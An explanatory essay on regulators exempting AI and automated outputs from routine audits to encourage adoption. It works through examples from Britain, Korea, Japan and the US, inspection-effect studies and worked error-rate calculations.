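# Exempting AI outputs from routine audits to encourage adoption

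## What audit relief is and why regulators offer it

Audit relief is a rule or promise that a regulator will check certain outputs less often, less deeply or not at all. Regulators usually give it in return for something, which in the following cases is the use of an automated system. Italy's tax authority skips some document checks for taxpayers who accept a pre-filled return unchanged. American railways have won permission to inspect track by eye less often while automated equipment measures it. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, raises the idea of lighter inspection for firms that adopt approved compliance AI.

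Audits take up a firm's time and money, because its staff have to find records, keep a lorry waiting at the roadside or walk an inspector round the plant. A regulator that wants firms to adopt a system but has no budget to pay them can offer some relief from audits instead.

Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) is unusually open about the exchange in its earned recognition scheme for lorry and bus operators, which uses ordinary monitoring software, not AI. The operator needs a validated IT system that tracks vehicle maintenance and drivers' hours. Every four weeks, the system alerts the agency if the operator has missed a target by more than a set amount. "In exchange", DVSA (2022) writes in the scheme guide, the operator may face fewer "inconvenient and costly" roadside checks and visits. The agency also benefits because its inspectors can spend their time on the worst offenders.

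Economists have another explanation for why regulators can use inspections as an incentive. Legislatures often cap fines; many American states, for example, limit the penalty for an environmental violation to a sum such as $5,000 a day. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe a result by the economist Harrington for this situation. If the agency sorts firms into two groups by past performance and treats one group more severely, a firm may comply even when compliance costs more than the fine it could expect this year, because it values a place in the more lenient group.

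Some regulators choose not to offer audit relief. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the terms of a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) program that was "enforcement neutral", meaning the EPA gave participants no relief and did not subject non-participants to extra scrutiny. By contrast, the EPA's later Performance Track program rewarded members with less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews.

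### The terms

A routine audit is a scheduled or random check of outputs, records or premises, made without prior suspicion. Inspections and human review count if they fit that description. Audit relief does not normally cover checks prompted by suspicion. For example, when DVSA launched its scheme, it said it would still stop vehicles in an obviously dangerous condition.

An output is a single result of a system, such as a test result, an eligibility decision, a tax return or a prescription renewal. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) adopts a definition from the US standards institute NIST under which AI outputs include predictions, recommendations and decisions. Here, the word also covers the results of simple software.

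The undetected error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and not caught by any check. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 300 of them wrong, and auditors find 30 of the errors. The other 270 go undetected, so the rate is 2.7%. A regulator can only estimate this rate because it includes outputs nobody reviewed.

Audit relief makes a check less likely but does not change the duty to comply. DVSA warns that an accredited operator whose lorry fails an inspection faces the same sanction as anyone else.

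### Outputs, systems and organizations

A promise to stop auditing can mean several things, because an auditor can examine a single output, the system that produced it, or the organization that uses the system. A regulator can exempt one of these and still audit the others.

The British scheme treats these separately. The relief applies to one vehicle on the road on one day, which is the nearest equivalent to a single output. The monitoring software still needs DVSA's validation, and the operator still has to pass an audit on entry and another every two years, covering matters from maintenance to driver training. However, these audits examine few individual cases. In one of DVSA's examples, the auditor of a bus company with three licences and 117 vehicles looks at 15 vehicle records and 15 driver records. That is enough to see whether the company has a working maintenance procedure, but far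 too few to catch most individual lapses.

A different weakness of checks on the system is that they can go out of date, which matters more for AI than for software that changes once a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit can only show that one specific model met a rule on one date, and the provider may later put a different model behind the same name. After 8 October 2026, for instance, an audit result for gemini-3.7-flash describes a model that users no longer reach under that name, and they cannot tell this from the responses. A regulator that stops checking outputs because the system passed its audit is therefore assuming that the system has not changed.

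*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside assessment of leading AI developers' safety and security practices. Even if such an assessment found that a company tests its models carefully, it would not show whether a particular patient's prescription renewal was right.

The first question about any offer of audit relief is which audits it removes. Exempting outputs while still auditing the system and the organization is a much smaller concession than removing all three audits.

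### Relief as recognition and relief as bait

Regulators give relief for two quite different reasons, and they do not always make clear which one applies.

Regulators can offer relief as recognition when they already have evidence that the outputs are more accurate than most, because auditing them at the old rate would waste everyone's time. DVSA's scheme admits only operators that have held a licence for at least two years and have had no regulatory action beyond a warning in the last two. Inspectors also do something like this without a formal scheme. *Do Regulators Respond to Voluntary Pollution Control Efforts?* (Decker, 2005) found that in two of four manufacturing industries, state regulators made fewer inspections at plants that reported lower toxic releases per unit of output. It did not find this pattern in the other two.

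A regulator can also offer relief to encourage adoption before anyone knows how accurate the system's outputs will be.

South Korea rewards food firms with audit relief for automating their record-keeping, though the rules don't concern AI. Food firms there work under HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point), a method in which a firm identifies the production steps where a hazard could enter the food, called critical control points, and monitors them. "Smart HACCP" replaces handwritten monitoring logs with real-time digital records. Kim, Ahn and Kim (2021) explain that these records let staff react at once when a reading goes outside its limits and are harder to falsify. According to a government briefing from February 2026, *2026년 HACCP 사업 설명회* (2026), firms that automate at least 60% of their critical control points are exempt from the on-site evaluation and evaluate themselves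 instead.

In a February 2025 notice, *식품 및 축산물 안전관리인증기준 일부개정고시* (2025), the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety widened a set of incentives, saying it wanted Smart HACCP to be used more widely. It extended bonus points at certification reviews to more types of business. It also relaxed the requirement for displaying the Smart HACCP symbol, from automating every critical control point to automating 60% of them.

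There is a reasonable case for the Korean exemption, since falsified logs are a problem and a visiting inspector may not spot them. But a trustworthy temperature record does not guarantee a safe product, and the briefing ties the exemption to registering the equipment, without mentioning the firm's previous scores. The same briefing describes a rule for cabbage kimchi that is much more of a reward for past performance. Kimchi makers used to get an on-site evaluation every year, regardless of their scores. From February 2026 they can skip it if they scored well the year before and also treat the disinfection of ingredients as a critical control point.

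Audit relief offered as bait, to encourage adoption, needs more safeguards than relief granted in recognition of a good record. With recognition, the regulator has a measurement from before the relief and can use it to detect later deterioration. Bait removes checks just as a new system goes into use, when its operators know least about how it fails. It also reaches parties that have never shown they can do without supervision. The magazine strategy+business summarizes a study of the EPA's Audit Policy, under which companies police their own environmental compliance. Companies with good records benefited from "inspection holidays", but those with a history of violations showed no statistically significant improvement and needed as much scrutiny as before. The study concerns self-policing, not automated systems, but a regulator offering bait makes the same kind of promise to the same mix of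 firms.

Korea has some of this protection. According to the official guide to self-evaluation, *2026년 식품 및 축산물 HACCP 자체평가 따라하기* (2026), a firm forms a team that includes its HACCP manager, scores itself on the official evaluation sheet and submits the result. Officials then check the paperwork and make a surprise inspection of any firm that submits nothing or carries out the evaluation badly. Firms that did well the previous year only have to send their supporting records if asked.

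### The adopter's choice

Whether relief brings about adoption at all depends on the adopter's own arithmetic. Let G be what the adopter gains in a year from greater accuracy, S the audit costs that relief saves it, and K the yearly cost of adopting the system. It adopts when

G + S > K

A hypothetical firm handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 3% of them wrong. A new system would cut the error rate to 2%, preventing 100 errors a year. Each error costs the firm $50 in rework, so G is $5,000. The regulator audits 10% of the cases, and each of these 1,000 audits costs the firm $20 in staff time. Relief would cut the audits to 200, so S is 800 × $20, or $16,000. The system costs $18,000 a year, so the firm would not adopt it for the $5,000 gain alone. Relief raises the total benefit to $21,000, so the firm adopts the system.

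If each error instead costs the firm $250, the accuracy gain alone is worth $25,000, and the firm would buy the system without relief. Relief then gives the firm $16,000 without changing its decision. Relief therefore matters most to adopters who gain little from accuracy, and these are common where mistakes hurt someone other than the firm, such as a patient, a customer or the treasury.

Fines make the problem worse. Suppose a firm is fined $100 for each error an audit finds, and there are two firms where the new system would not improve accuracy, so G is zero for both.

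- A careful firm gets 1% of its cases wrong. Each audit it avoids saves $20 of staff time and, on average, $1 in fines. Over 800 audits that comes to $16,800, less than the system costs, and the firm declines.
- A careless firm gets 10% wrong. Each audit it avoids saves $20 plus $10, or $24,000 in all. It adopts.

This adoption gives the public no extra accuracy, and the firm that came forward is the one the regulator had most reason to audit. Real firms are rarely so calculating, and many will not know their own error rates, but audit relief still attracts any firm that expects audits to go badly.

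A monitoring system can also record the firm's own failings for inspectors to find. This gives a firm with something to hide another reason not to adopt the system, which the promise of fewer inspections helps offset.

The regulator could instead lower K by subsidizing the system. If it paid $14,000 and left the audits alone, the first firm would adopt because its $5,000 gain would exceed its remaining $4,000 cost. The careless firm would not adopt, since the system is worth nothing to it. Unlike relief, a subsidy attracts firms that gain from accuracy without also attracting those that gain from not being checked. But a subsidy costs public money, while relief saves inspectors' time. Korea offers both relief and subsidies. In 2026 it is covering 60% of the cost of Smart HACCP equipment for 50 small firms, on systems costing up to 20 million won.

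Relief can also encourage useful investment. *Voluntary Environmental Investment and Responsive Regulation* (Maxwell and Decker, 2006) uses a game-theoretic model to study firms that invest voluntarily to make existing rules cheaper to obey. According to Innes and Sam's summary, such an investment can lower the chance of enforcement, and this prospect encourages the firm to invest. This is a healthy form of relief, but it depends on the investment actually making compliance cheaper, which the careless firm's system did not do.

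### The audit as a measuring instrument

Regulators use audits both to catch errors and to learn how many there are. If audits stop, the number of known errors falls, whatever happens to the actual number. The table continues the example of the first firm and the careless one, on the assumption that auditors pick cases at random and find every error in them.

| Firm | Outputs audited | Wrong outputs | Errors found | Undetected error rate |
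|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, before relief | 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 2.70% |
| First firm, after relief | 200 | 200 | 4 | 1.96% |
| Careless firm, before relief | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9.00% |
| Careless firm, after relief | 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 9.80% |

The first firm now lets fewer errors through than before, while the careless firm lets more through. Errors found still drop at both, by 87% at the first and 80% at the careless one, so a regulator that counts only the errors found would report two successes. With no audits, it would find no errors, and both firms' records would look perfect.

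The share of audited cases that are wrong is a better guide. It falls from 3% to 2% at the first firm and stays at 10% at the careless one. But the regulator can compute this share only while someone keeps checking outputs at random, and the first firm's 2% is already based on only four errors.

The evidence that replaces an audit tends to come from the party with an interest in the result. DVSA has no direct access to its operators' data or systems. Four of its five maintenance targets concern paperwork and procedure: whether inspection records are complete, correctly filled in and on time, and whether someone acted on reported defects. Only the fifth, the share of vehicles that pass the MOT roadworthiness test at the first attempt, comes from an outside examination of the vehicles, which probably makes it the most valuable.

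The old audit may also have measured errors poorly. Karanicolas, who wants agencies to "honestly assess" their AI systems through auditing and evaluation, also warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. If reviewers passed most errors, the true error rate was higher than the reports suggested, and ending the review loses less than it seems to. A regulator can check this by having someone re-examine a sample of cases that the reviewers passed, but it has to do so while the audit is still running, because the earlier error rate is much harder to recover afterward.

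## Measuring what the present audit catches and deters

An audit catches some errors and prevents others by making people expect a check. A regulator considering dropping an audit needs to estimate both. Estimating the errors caught is mostly arithmetic, but estimating those prevented takes an experiment or something close to one.

### Errors the audit finds

The number of wrong outputs that get past the audit is

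undetected errors = N × e × (1 − a × d)

where N is the number of outputs, e is the share that are wrong, a is the share that auditors examine, and d is the chance that an auditor who examines a wrong output spots the error. Dividing by N gives the undetected error rate. The formula assumes that auditors pick outputs at random. If they go for suspicious cases first, a should be the share of the wrong outputs that they examine, which is probably higher than their share of all outputs.

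In a hypothetical benefits office, clerks decide 10,000 applications a year and get 4% of them wrong. Auditors re-read half of the decisions and catch 80% of the errors in those they re-read. That leaves 10,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 240, errors undetected. The office buys an automated system that gets only 3% wrong, and cuts the audits to 5% of decisions. The undetected errors are now 10,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.8), or 288. The system makes 100 fewer errors than the clerks did, but 48 more go undetected. If the office had ended the audits, all 300 of the system's errors would have gone undetected.

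To break even, the system's error rate has to fall to

e(old) × (1 − a(old) × d) / (1 − a(new) × d)

which here is 4% × 0.6 / 0.96, or 2.5%. The heavier the old audit, the more accurate the replacement has to be. An office that had audited only 10% of the clerks' decisions would have let 368 errors through, and the 3% system would have been an easy improvement.

The value of *a* should come from audits that took place, since there are often fewer of these than planned. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a program of targeted inspections at dangerous workplaces. In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) could find no such inspection for 22% of the workplaces assigned one, even a year after the program year ended.

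The detection rate, d, is the hardest number to get, and the decision can depend on it. Suppose the office's auditors skim the files and spot only 20% of the errors. The clerks' work then has 360 undetected errors and the system's has 297, so the same offer of relief becomes a good one.

The office can estimate d by re-examining a sample of the files that the auditors passed. Say the auditors found 160 errors in their 5,000 files, and a senior reviewer who re-reads 500 of the other 4,840 finds 4 more. At that rate, the auditors missed about 39 errors, so d is 160/199, or about 80%. An estimate based on four errors is imprecise, so the office would want a larger sample before relying on it.

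The senior reviewer may also miss the same errors as the auditors. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) describes random tax audits as good at uncovering unreported self-employment income and abuses of tax credits, but poor at measuring evasion by the very wealthy, partly because a random sample contains too few of them and partly because the audits miss sophisticated schemes. For errors that an audit's methods miss, d is close to zero, and a re-examination by the same methods would not reveal this. Automation can also change d, because an auditor who has spent years finding clerks' typing mistakes may not notice that a system applies one rule wrongly in every file.

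### Errors the audit prevents

So far e has been fixed. But people who expect an audit may take more care or cheat less, in which case e depends on a. An audit that deters everyone and a useless audit both find no errors, so a regulator that looks only at the number of catches cannot tell them apart and might abolish the one that works.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), a study of OSHA press releases about safety violations, uses the standard distinction between specific deterrence, the effect on the firm that the regulator singles out, and general deterrence, the effect on other firms that want to avoid the same treatment. A count of the problems that audits catch leaves out both specific deterrence, when a firm behaves better after being audited, and general deterrence, when firms behave better because they might be audited.

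Audits may change how the people around an AI system behave. A vendor decides how much testing to pay for, an operator decides whether to look into an odd result, and an applicant decides what to put on the form. A system that had a 3% error rate in a trial with full audits may do worse once all of them know that few outputs are audited.

How much worse is hard to say in general. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a paper on how the US Internal Revenue Service could choose whom to audit, calls the evidence on deterrence mixed and notes that researchers know little about whether taxpayers have any idea how likely they are to be audited. It also says that broad deterrence needs some randomness, because people who know that no audit is coming may stop complying. With a published promise of audit relief, people would know that no audit is coming.

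### The Danish tax experiment

The best evidence on when that matters comes from a Danish study of ordinary income tax, which did not involve AI. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. In the first year, a random half received thorough audits and the other half were deliberately left unaudited. The following year, randomly selected people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

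The design measures three things separately. The first-year audits show how much people were evading. Comparing the audited and unaudited halves a year later shows the specific deterrence of having been audited. Comparing what people with and without a letter went on to report shows the effect of the threat alone.

The results depended on who reported the income. Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, reports directly to the tax authority, and neither the audits nor the letters changed what people reported. For income that only the taxpayer reports, evasion was substantial, and both the audits and the letters had significant effects. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

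There is almost nothing for an audit to catch or deter in income reported by third parties. This is strong evidence for audit relief where an output rests on independently reported data. The experiment used random assignment and a large sample, and it tested catching and deterring together, which few studies do.

But the audits were redundant because someone else was already supplying the figures. Relief can safely remove the audit only if the third-party reports keep coming and the authority keeps comparing them with the returns. The third party must also have no stake in the error. Data from a subsidiary of the firm that wants relief are not independent, because the firm can manipulate them.

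The finding also covers only income that a third party reported. When an Italian taxpayer accepts a pre-filled return unchanged, the tax authority can be fairly confident in the wages and interest already on it, but the acceptance is no evidence about a cash job that nobody reported. The Danish evidence supports relief tied to the pre-filled figures, but relief for the whole return would also cover income for which the same experiment found that audits matter.

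The evidence is weaker still for outputs that involve judgment. Once the income figures are right, working out the tax mostly means applying fixed rules, whereas an AI system that makes judgments can start from accurate data and still reach a wrong decision. If it renews prescriptions, a pharmacy's records may establish when the patient last collected the drug, but not whether renewing it is safe. No independent source can confirm the patient's account of side effects. A regulator could use the Danish result to argue for fewer checks on the collection dates, but would need other evidence before it stopped checking the renewals.

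### What happens after an inspector leaves

The best-known evidence on inspecting premises, rather than checking figures as tax audits do, is a study of workplace safety in California, which also involves no AI. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

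The random selection matters because inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint. As Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress, inspected workplaces therefore often have more injuries than others. Injury rates also tend to fall after a spike, whether or not an inspector comes, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the inspection's effect. From 1996 to 2006, California's agency chose workplaces at random within dangerous industries. The researchers matched each inspected firm with the one closest in number of employees in the same industry and region.

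They also measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and make firms keep them properly, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even if no more workers are hurt. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few of them for poor records. Under audit relief, firms may record fewer incidents once nobody inspects their records, and the drop may be mistaken for an improvement. Before relief starts, the regulator should therefore choose a measure of harm that does not depend on the audit.

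Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. A list of violations found on the day of the visit would have shown almost none of this. The study found no detectable effect on sales, employment or business survival, though it could not rule out small losses.

The 9.4% may understate what a regulator would lose by ending inspections. The comparison firms were in the same lottery and could also have been inspected, so any effect of the threat of inspection cancelled out between the two groups. Levine says the method does not measure the threat's impact on other workplaces. On the other hand, the figure may overstate the effect of inspections elsewhere, because the sample contained only single-site firms in high-hazard industries, where an inspector has more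 to correct than in an average office.

### Later tests of the inspection result

The same team ran a larger study of OSHA's targeted program, which chose workplaces by lottery when a local office could not visit all those on its list. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports a sample of 13,251 workplaces and a smaller effect. Being selected in the lottery reduced injuries serious enough to need days off work by 3% over four years. Among workplaces actually inspected, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.07.

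Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection under the same program prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Some of the difference from the 4% figure probably comes from the longer period. Some may come from the comparison group, since inspectors visited 24% of those workplaces within the next three years and the 4% figure is not adjusted for this.

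Inspections look cheap even at the lower estimate. Johnson and colleagues' 2017 report uses a cost of about $50,000 for an injury of this kind, so preventing 0.8 of them is worth about $40,000, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

Independent researchers have also found an effect, although a shorter one. OSHA inspected workplaces far more often if their injury rate was above a cutoff, and *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces on either side of it. Inspections reduced the more serious cases in the following calendar year but not after that, and the effect was clearer in manufacturing than in health services. If benefits fade after a year in some industries, an agency that stops inspecting will lose them sooner than the California study suggests.

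Reviews of the wider literature have become more favorable to inspections. A 2013 Cochrane review, as summarized by Temple University, judged the evidence that inspections improve safety to be uncertain because the studies were generally weak and inconsistent. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (confidence interval 3% to 43%). Their results vary far more than chance would explain, most of the studies are observational, and the two most recent show a reduction of only 11%. A regulator with no data of its own would do better to plan on a reduction of 3% to 10%, the range in the randomized studies, and to bear in mind that even this range comes from dangerous workplaces and may not apply elsewhere.

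The review's findings also help identify which audits a regulator can most safely give up. Earlier reviews found that the first visit has the greatest effect on compliance, which is a reason to exempt firms that auditors have already visited before exempting newcomers. High penalties, but not low ones, made enforcement more effective, so dropping an audit with trivial consequences may lose little deterrence.

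Inspecting one workplace seems to deter violations more at the same company's other workplaces than at those of other companies. Johnson and colleagues (2017) tracked workplaces whose parent company had been inspected at another site. The serious injury rate at these workplaces fell by 2.2% over four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same OSHA region as the inspected site. They detected no change at neighboring workplaces with other owners. This may be partly because OSHA can cite a company for a repeat violation if another of its sites broke the same standard in the previous three years. If a company uses one automated system at all its sites, checking outputs at a few of them could protect the rest, provided the company knows that the regulator will treat an error at one site as a warning to all of them.

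A regulator can run a small version of these experiments before it offers relief. It could suspend audits for a random group of operators for a year, or send a random group letters announcing extra audits, and track harm using data collected independently of the audit. If harm doesn't change in a reasonably large trial, the audit probably deters little.

### The comparison a regulator needs

With estimates of both effects, the regulator can compare automated outputs under reduced audits with the present process under present audits. Comparing only the system's error rate with the clerks' leaves out the errors the audits were catching. Comparing operators who volunteered for a scheme with those who did not is also misleading. Levine gives the example of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members have injury rates far below their industry average. A below-average rate is a condition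 of joining and staying, so members would look safe even if the programs had no effect.

The table uses the benefits office example again, but with a better system that gets only 2% of decisions wrong. Throughout, auditors spot 80% of the errors in the decisions they examine.

| Arrangement | Wrong outputs | Share audited | Undetected errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks, present audits | 400 | 50% | 240 |
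| System, present audits | 200 | 50% | 120 |
| System, reduced audits | 200 | 5% | 192 |
| System, reduced audits, people less careful | 250 | 5% | 240 |

Relief reduces undetected errors from 240 to 192. In the last row, losing deterrence raises the error rate by half a percentage point, which erases the whole gain. An office that had estimated only what the audit catches would have expected 48 fewer undetected errors but seen no reduction.

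Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If an undetected error costs applicants $300 on average when a clerk makes it and $400 when the system does, the third row comes to $76,800 a year, compared with $72,000 for the clerks, and relief does slightly more harm than good. The regulator should also include the cost of waiting. If clerks take three weeks over an application that the system decides in a minute, some applicants will miss a rent payment in the meantime.

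The present audits may not last, whatever the regulator decides. Schubert and colleagues report that workplace inspections by Germany's state labor inspectorates fell from 624,014 in 1991 to 133,564 in 2023. If staff cuts reduce the benefits office's audits from 50% to 20% of decisions, the clerks' undetected errors will rise to 336, and even the original 3% system would then be an improvement.

How the agency uses the freed auditors can matter more than the system's accuracy. Relief spares the office 4,500 audits a year. If the auditors moved to another program where 10% of decisions are wrong, they would find 360 errors there a year, far more than the 72 extra errors that relief lets through compared with full auditing. Johnson and colleagues estimated in a 2023 study that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where they would do the most good.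 If the agency cuts the auditors' posts instead, there is no such benefit.

Finally, the regulator has to ask whether and when the office would adopt the system without relief. If it would never adopt, 240 errors a year would go undetected. If it would adopt after a delay, 240 a year would go undetected until then and 120 a year afterward. Over five years, immediate adoption with relief leaves 960 errors undetected. Refusing relief leaves 840 if adoption then takes two years and 1,080 if it takes four. Over that period, harm from delay can therefore justify relief only if adoption would otherwise take more than three years.

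Temporary relief can beat both choices. Two years of reduced audits followed by a return to the old level would give 744 undetected errors over the five years, if the office adopts the system at once and keeps it after the relief ends. The office is more likely to keep the system if running it costs little compared with installing it.

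## Choosing the legal form of the relief

A regulator can promise not to check or not to punish. People often confuse the two, partly because "safe harbor" is used loosely for both. Strictly, a safe harbor protects a party from penalty or liability if it does specified things, but the party can still be subject to every inspection. Audit relief can leave all penalties in force, as it does for British lorry operators.

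In the earlier example, cancelling 800 of each firm's 1,000 yearly audits saved the careful firm $16,800 and the careless one $24,000. If the regulator instead keeps all the audits and waives the $100 fines, the careful firm saves $1,000 and the careless one $10,000. The waiver saves both firms less, but it saves the careless firm ten times as much as the careful one and removes a reason to fix errors. On the other hand, the regulator still finds 100 errors a year at the careless firm, so it soon learns that the firm is careless.

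Legal forms of relief differ in which checks they remove, who has to prove what, what information the regulator still receives and how the relief ends. The simplest forms cut back an existing audit, as in the Italian tax and American railway cases. Other forms sound as generous but remove no audit.

### Longer intervals between inspections

Japan offers refineries and chemical plants fewer official inspections if they adopt sensors, AI or other monitoring technology. Under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, prefectural officials inspect an ordinary plant every year and again after substantial alterations. A certified plant does both inspections itself, according to a March 2026 status report from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

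Certification also lets a plant run longer without stopping. Under the older scheme, according to METI's 2023 design paper, an ordinary plant stopped for inspection once a year and a certified one typically every four years. From 2017, a plant with the highest, "super" certification could choose any interval up to eight years. Longer intervals are valuable because a refinery produces nothing during a shutdown. Super certification required new technology such as networked sensors and big data. Nozawa (2019), in the refiner JXTG's technical review, describes it as part of a policy of rewarding "safety investment".

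A new scheme has been replacing the old one since 21 December 2023. Its level A certification lasts seven years and its level B certification lasts five. Level B plants must use technology that makes on-site work more efficient, such as anomaly detection. Level A plants must also use technology that makes predictions, or that supports or replaces human decisions. METI deliberately prescribes no particular technology, so AI is only one way to qualify. Maruzen Petrochemical's plant in Chiba, which has level A certification, is building a data platform that uses AI, according to a 2025 METI progress report.

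The relief partly recognizes a plant's record and partly encourages it to adopt the technology. METI's application manual (2024) excludes plants that have operated for less than two years or have had a serious gas accident in the last two. But METI's summary of the requirements gives no minimum accuracy for the technology, and the design paper suggested that a first-time applicant might need only a plan to introduce some of it.

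The new scheme also leaves the governor with less information. Certified plants used to submit their inspection records, but now they keep them, and officials see them only if they visit. A plant still needs permission for major alterations, but it can report others afterward and only has to record minor ones. METI justifies this on the grounds that applicants must now prove they can check their own legal compliance, with more than one department confirming whether an alteration needs official permission.

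Past violations give reason to worry about that arrangement. In June 2003, three plants lost their certification for filing records of wall-thickness measurements and other tests that they had never carried out, according to a list published by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency. In May 2021, Taiyo Oil told METI that its Shikoku refinery had failed to report a gas leak and to apply for permission for repairs. Officials visited that November and found more violations. METI (2022) revoked the certification, citing failures that ran from April 2011 to September 2021. The arrangement had not exposed these failures for about ten years, and the process that ended them began with the company's own report.

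Counts of known violations are of limited help because, as Taiyo's case shows, a violation can stay out of them for a long time. In December 2021, METI told an advisory council, in a paper it later corrected, that certified plants had broken the law 24 times in ten years, at 18 sites. There were 83 certified sites at the time. Minutes of a METI committee (March 2026) record one certified site with a violation in 2025, which may well be an improvement.

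METI still audits the organization. Before certification, its inspectors spend three days at an A plant or two at a B plant, and the design paper provides for another visit around the middle of the term. At renewal, a plant with a clean record has a one-day interview instead of a site inspection. The site inspection returns after a serious accident, after a worker dies or needs at least four days off, or, in most cases, after a second legal violation.

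This last condition gives operators a reason to hide violations, because METI planned, in principle, to count the ones they report. An operator of an A plant who reports two violations faces a three-day inspection and a renewal fee of at least 6.3 million yen, while one who conceals them pays under 1.8 million yen. Required reporting procedures and the mid-term visit reduce this incentive, but any scheme that counts self-reported faults creates it.

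METI can also revoke a certification, after which the site cannot reapply for two years. Revocation does not shut an operator out for long. Taiyo's refinery lost its certification in March 2022 and gained a B certification under the new scheme in September 2025.

As of March 2026, 85 sites were certified, 23 of them under the new scheme. The old scheme accepts applications until 20 December 2026, and certificates issued during the transition can remain valid until June 2030, so both sets of terms will coexist for years.

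Most of the benefit probably goes to large companies. In a survey for the METI committee, fewer than 20% of firms used AI to spot early signs of equipment trouble, but more than half of those with over 1,000 employees did. Some of these large firms would presumably have adopted it even without the relief. The committee's officials also listed as an unsolved problem how to apply the technology requirement while AI advances so quickly. Every large plant may soon meet a requirement that was demanding in 2023.

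The offer let super-certified operators choose their own inspection methods, but METI found that most kept to the official standards. Operators may not want to choose their own methods if they would have to defend that choice alone after an accident. The ministry responded by letting A plants use standards that an approved private body has evaluated.

### No-action letters

In a no-action letter, an agency tells a named company that it does not intend to take action against the company over a described product. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave one to Upstart, an online lending platform, in 2017. Upstart was the first company to receive one under a new policy, according to JD Supra's *Fintech Legal Report* (2022). Upstart's AI model helped decide which applicants to approve and how to price their loans, using information beyond traditional credit scores, such as education.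 The company wanted assurance that using the model did not violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending.

The promise was narrow. According to the terms quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*, it covered that law and its implementing regulation, and applied only to the model "as that model is described in the Request" and in a confidential compliance plan. A second letter, for three years, followed in November 2020. Reg Report's *Bureau issues new 'no-action letter' for online lending platform* (2020) summarizes it as a promise not to take supervisory or enforcement action under certain facts and circumstances.

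The 2020 letter lowered Upstart's risk of penalty, but in one respect it brought the company under closer supervision. American lenders do not ordinarily need the CFPB's approval to change a credit model. Under the letter, Upstart had to notify the bureau before making any significant change.

In a comparison the CFPB published in August 2019, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. The CFPB said the results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that called for further analysis. The figures are encouraging, but Upstart supplied them, and they compare its model with a hypothetical one rather than with another lender's actual decisions.

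In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an outside advocacy group, ran a different test, comparing Upstart's loan offers for imaginary applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. A few invented applicants cannot establish how a model treats Black borrowers in general, but the test was cheap, needed no access to the model, and raised a question that the average results had not. Upstart later agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to have a law firm monitor the fairness of its lending.

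The second letter ended early because the model was about to change. On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of new variables, and the bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, which would have ended it on 30 May (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter*, 2022). The company said it had to respond quickly to volatile credit markets (Reg Report, *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws*, 2022). The CFPB treated the application as a request to terminate the letter and did so in June, which left Upstart free to change its model without the bureau's review and approval (CFPB, 2022).

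Upstart evidently valued quick updates more than the protection. Relief attached to a fixed description of an AI system could run into the same problem. If every change requires a long review, the operator will either delay improvements or give up the relief. The regulator could agree with the operator in advance on which changes need review. For example, retraining on recent data might need only a notice and fresh test results, while new variables would need approval. The regulator would also need staff who can complete those reviews in weeks.

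The termination order also mentioned the risk that the public would misread the letter. A customer who hears that a regulator has promised to take no action may easily conclude that the regulator has tested and approved the product. An agency that issues such a letter should publish what it has and has not examined.

### Tolerance of failed pilots

A bank that tests a better system for detecting money laundering may find suspicious payments that its old system missed, and examiners may hold those against the bank. The safest legal course is therefore not to test the new system.

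In December 2018 the Federal Reserve, three other banking and credit union regulators and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, issued a joint statement to ease this fear. They said that examiners should not criticize a pilot program just because it failed. If an AI system found suspicious activity that the existing process had missed, the agencies would not automatically assume that process was deficient.

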